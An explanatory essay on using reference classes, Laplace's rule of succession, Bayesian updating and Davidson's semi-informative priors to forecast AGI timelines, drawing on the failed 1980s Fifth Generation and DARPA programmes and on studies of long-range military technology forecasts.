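The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea with Amos Tversky, often illustrated it with a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he joined a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. Its members, including an expert on school curricula, expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took another eight years to finish.

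### The choice of class

The textbook team had an obvious class to compare itself with, but most forecasters have several to choose from. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that someone has to decide which past events count as similar, so a forecast that starts from statistics still requires judgement.

Someone assessing the Fifth Generation plan in 1981 could reasonably have compared it with Japan's recent successes in cars and semiconductors and judged it promising. They could also reasonably have compared it with earlier AI forecasts, such as Herbert Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and judged it likely to fail. The comparison with cars and semiconductors impressed foreign governments, but it turned out to be the worse guide.

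In Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman recommends choosing more than one reference class and thinking harder if their statistics disagree. A forecaster can also check whether the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other. ICOT and DARPA both spent public money on hand-written rules and new kinds of computer. A company that trains neural networks with private money and already has paying customers differs from both more than they differed from each other, so comparing it with them is closer to drawing an analogy than to using a base rate.

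### State programmes and remembered failures

State AI programmes that set targets with deadlines form a very small reference class. ICOT planned applications in translation, question answering, speech, speaker identification, image storage and Go, and delivered none of them on time. DARPA delivered none of its three military applications as planned.

The reference class is also biased, because people remember failures better than successes. Suppose 20 programmes set ambitious targets and half succeeded. If people remember eight of the ten failures but only two of the ten successes, the success rate will seem to be 20 per cent instead of 50.

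Writers on AI often quote Simon's failed 1957 forecast about computer chess. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a much less famous forecast that proved correct. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997, which it did.

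Collections of old forecasts have a similar problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in the best-known collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collectors had links to the last two groups and might have found quite different forecasts if they had known other people.

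According to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works consist of a few anecdotes, with people who think it works listing successes and sceptics listing failures.

### Forecasts of military technology

A larger class of forecasts avoids some of this selection. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts for about 2020, taken from five sources written or published in the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A technology counted as fully available if anyone in the world had a tested prototype, sold it or used it, even experimentally.

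The average score was 0.76, but it varied a lot by subject.

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for visible targets | 0.50 |

Forecasts about information technology averaged 0.87 and those about physical technology 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a review that found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. The reviewer suggested that computers had been easier to forecast because their cost and power followed steady trends.

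One category scored lowest partly because the sources contradicted each other about whether laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would be available, so some of its forecasts had to be wrong.

AGI forecasters should not simply adopt the figure of 0.87. JIPDEC's application targets also concerned information technology, and they all failed. Many of the military forecasts needed only cheaper sensors and better networks to come true, and some were easy, such as the one that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. Kott and Perconti had no simple forecasting method to compare the results with, and they did not count important technologies that all five sources had missed. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, which probably made the scores unfairly low.

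Two of the sources forecast something close to DARPA's land vehicle, a robotic ground vehicle that armies would use as a scout by 2020. Seven of the nine scientists who judged this forecast called it entirely true. DARPA had wanted such a vehicle by 1993 and missed that date. The later forecasters allowed more than twenty years, and their forecast could be scored as true for much less than DARPA had asked for.

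A forecaster's measured success rate can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the forecaster's skill. Kott and Perconti cite another study, by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14 per cent of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. That study allowed a timing error of up to 30 per cent of the period between the forecast and the predicted year, so an event forecast 20 years ahead had to happen within six years of the predicted date. The military forecasts counted as successful if they came true at any time up to 2020, even many years before.

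The stricter rule can produce odd results. A follow-up study commissioned by Open Philanthropy applied it to a 1975 forecast of the antennas that three deep-space tracking stations would have in 1985. The stations had the predicted antennas in 1985, but they already had them in 1972, so the study counted the forecast as wrong by 13 years.

### Recent AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities seem to be the closest reference class for a new AGI forecast because they concern the same technology. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, AI reached or passed the median forecast on four of five tests, according to Epoch AI, whereas a well-judged median should be beaten only half the time. But these forecasts covered only test scores about a year ahead. A reference class drawn from 2022 and 2023, when language models surprised most experts according to Planned Obsolescence, would contain far more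 underestimates.

The survey does little to settle when AGI will arrive. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and their forecasts for 2025 were about as accurate as those of respondents who expected this later. Someone can predict next year's scores well and still be badly wrong about what those scores will lead to, as the 1980s planners were about what faster computers would lead to.

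### The rule of succession

A small class gives extreme frequencies. None of ICOT's six kinds of application arrived on time, but a success rate of zero would imply that such a target can never be met. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a more cautious estimate, the rule of succession:

$$\text{chance of success next time} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2}$$

The rule adds two imaginary trials to the real ones, one a success and one a failure. Six failures therefore give (0 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 1/8, or 12.5 per cent.

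This treats the six as separate trials, but the same institute worked on them using the same theory of reasoning, and its decision to concentrate on the machine hurt several applications at once. If they were really a single trial of one method, the record contains one failure and the estimate is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1/3.

The outcomes of the six applications were probably only partly correlated. Go programs failed mainly because nobody could write a good formula for judging positions, which has little to do with telling speakers apart. Statisticians often convert n related trials into a smaller number of independent ones by dividing n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.2, the six applications count as 6 / 2 = 3 trials, and the estimate is 1/5.

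| Record | Successes | Trials | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICOT's and DARPA's applications, counted separately | 0 | 9 | 9% |
| ICOT's applications, counted separately | 0 | 6 | 12.5% |
| ICOT's applications as one bet | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| AI test scores in 2025 as one bet | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| AI test scores in 2025, counted separately | 4 | 5 | 71% |
| Military forecasts judged at least half true | 66 | 81 | 81% |

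The estimates run from 9 to 81 per cent, and most of the difference comes from the choice of reference class. Kahneman advises thinking harder when classes disagree this much, which here mostly means looking at current evidence.

### Evidence from the present

A forecaster estimating the chance that OpenAI will meet its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 could start from ICOT's record, then adjust for the fact that the best AI systems can already finish test tasks that take people about a working week. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds of success are the starting odds multiplied by the chance of seeing this evidence if OpenAI will meet the target, divided by the chance of seeing it if OpenAI will miss.

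Forecasters have to guess these chances. Suppose the evidence had an 80 per cent chance of appearing if OpenAI is going to succeed and a 20 per cent chance if it is going to fail. Seeing the evidence then multiplies the odds of success by four. A starting estimate of 1/8, or odds of 1 to 7, rises to 4 to 7, or 36 per cent, and a starting estimate of 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2, rises to 4 to 2, or 67 per cent. The table keeps the 80 per cent fixed and varies the 20 per cent.

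| Chance of the evidence if OpenAI will miss | Starting from 1/8 | Starting from 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 50% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% | 80% |

The way a forecaster counts the old failures affects the forecast about as much as a fourfold disagreement about the new evidence. Someone who rejects an early AGI date because "AI has failed before" may be relying mostly on a decision to count related failures as separate ones.

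The same calculation shows what went wrong in 1981. The planners' evidence was a handful of expert systems that worked in narrow fields. Such systems were likely to exist whether or not machines would soon translate and converse. If the chance of their existing was 90 per cent given that the plan would succeed and 80 per cent given that it would fail, they should have raised the odds of success by only an eighth. The planners seem to have asked whether the evidence was consistent with success, but they should also have asked how likely it was if the plan was going to fail.

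Related pieces of evidence, like related failures, should not be counted as if they were independent. Two independent findings that each raise the odds fourfold raise them sixteenfold together, which would increase the forecaster's probability from 1/8 to 70 per cent. But if both findings come from METR's report on Anthropic, together they may justify little more than a single fourfold increase, which would give 36 per cent.

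### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule has a serious weakness for this purpose because it gives a 50 per cent chance of success, (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), before any trials. Hardly anyone would give an ambitious research project even odds on no evidence. The estimate of 1/3 after a single failure comes largely from that 50 per cent starting point.

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) developed a fuller version of the rule for AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and afterwards learned only how much effort was going into the field and that AGI had not arrived.

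If each year of research counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. But it would also have given a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. The 20 per cent estimate is too high because it follows from that absurd first-year estimate.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the starting chance. If it is 1/N and n trials have failed, the chance on the next trial is

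$$p = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

where v sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting view. When v is 1 and N is 2, this is Laplace's rule for an unbroken run of failures. A forecaster who gives a new AI target one chance in ten at the start, with v still at 1, gets 1/16 after six separate failures and 1/11 after one shared failure. These are much closer together than 1/8 and 1/3, so the argument about how to count matters less to someone who was sceptical from the beginning.

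To choose a starting chance for AGI, Davidson used several reference classes:

| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
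| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considered the first class the most relevant and the last the least, although the last had the best data. He thought all the arguments were fairly weak and settled on about 1/300. The figure for conjectures now shows how a class can go out of date, because it comes from a time when people had to solve them with little help from AI.

If the chance of AGI starts at 1/300 a year, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. A long record of failure is therefore a much better reason to doubt that AGI will come quickly than to say it is almost impossible. Davidson concluded that the failures up to 2020 could not by themselves push the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 per cent. Anyone with a much lower figure must have thought from the start that AGI would take centuries.

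When he counted each year as a trial, his central estimate for 2036 was 4 per cent. It rose to 8 per cent when he counted growth in research work instead, and to about 15 per cent when he counted growth in computing, because both were increasing fast. After he combined these methods and allowed an initial 10 per cent chance that AGI was impossible, his estimate was 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

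If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the estimate would fall to 4.6 per cent. To raise it to 50 per cent, a forecaster must believe that today's evidence is about 21 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. That claim is strong but not absurd, since AI has passed some milestones, such as matching the best competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest, decades before experts expected.

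Davidson deliberately left out how close AI systems were to AGI. He also wrote that his method is less useful when people can measure and extrapolate progress towards a goal. Forecasters now have imperfect measures of this kind, so his figures are better as a check on an argument's starting point than as a forecast.

### Is the old record relevant?

The best argument for taking the 1980s seriously is that forecasters still reason as the planners did. The planners saw machines perform well on selected tasks and expected broad ability to follow within about ten years. Many specialists took part, and in Tokyo hardly anyone challenged the timetable. Large budgets and rivalry between countries gave people reasons to promise early results, and both exist again. Anthropic's computing commitments alone are hundreds of times the total cost of Strategic Computing.

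These similarities have limits. Rivalry and money make promises less trustworthy, but they don't make the technology harder, and the extra money pays for computing that ICOT could not have bought. Specialists in the 1980s also agreed less than they seemed to; vision researchers, for example, objected to DARPA's schedule.

The most important difference from the 1980s is that developers have tested today's basic method at a large scale. JIPDEC never tested its assumption about faster inference, whereas developers of neural networks have seen abilities improve as they increased the computing used in training by many powers of ten. They have much less evidence that abilities will keep improving until AI can do open-ended work without supervision. That assumption is the part of an AGI forecast that most resembles the planners' mistake.

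Revenue is weaker evidence of future progress than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning at a rate of $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025, nearly five times the rate a year earlier. But expert systems had paying users too. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and they saved it an estimated $10 million a year. The products were useful, but the revenue from them did not help the next stage of AI arrive on schedule.

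Today's forecasters also revise their dates far more often than ICOT did. This limits how long a mistake can mislead people, but it doesn't make any single forecast more likely to be right.

A forecast should give the 1980s programmes about as much weight as one or two failed bets. Current evidence should easily outweigh them when a target involves only software and work that can be checked. They deserve more weight when a target also needs robots, unsupervised work in unfamiliar situations or an idea that nobody has had yet.

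### Practices for forecasters

Forecasters can draw several habits from the 1980s record, but the evidence that these habits improve accuracy is uneven. Open Philanthropy found very few studies that could show what makes long-range forecasts more accurate.

Forecasts should define their outcome by how AI is used. People could argue for years about whether "AGI by 2030" had come true. "By the end of 2030, a named company will let AI run its research for three months without people checking the results" is much easier to settle, and a high test score can't satisfy it. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would by 2000 extend to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which nobody can score. A clear definition makes it possible to learn from mistakes, but that doesn't show that it prevents them. Russell and Norvig's chess forecast was precise and correct, but it was also based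 on thirty years of steady ratings.

Forecasters can record probabilities as numbers to avoid ambiguity. In 1961 American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote that phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Training in probability may also help. In an experiment in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, volunteers given about an hour of training in base rates and probabilities were roughly a tenth more accurate than those given none. Most of the tournament's questions looked only one to six months ahead, so the gain may not carry over to ten-year forecasts.

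If a forecast relies on progress from neural networks trained on checkable tasks, the forecaster should state this and specify what result would show that the method had stopped working. JIPDEC could have done the same for its assumption about faster machines. This advice is based on such examples rather than on experiments.

Correlated bets should be counted once. This follows from the arithmetic of probability, so it needs no experimental support. The hard part is noticing that the bets are correlated. Before adding up several forecasts or pieces of evidence, a forecaster can ask what single discovery would make all of them wrong.

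*Forecasts should have a review date.* Even the best-known long-range forecasting exercises that Open Philanthropy examined seem never to have been checked by the people who produced or paid for them. Lerner, Robertson and Goldstein (2015), cited by Kott and Perconti, concluded from case studies of health technologies that frequent revisions improve accuracy. Part of any gain may come from forecasting closer to the event.

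How often a forecast needs review depends on its subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead and started from the view that predictability fades at different speeds for different subjects. National borders can stay the same for decades, while AI forecasts made in August 2026 needed large changes by November. Fixing the review dates in advance also stops a forecaster from waiting for favourable news.
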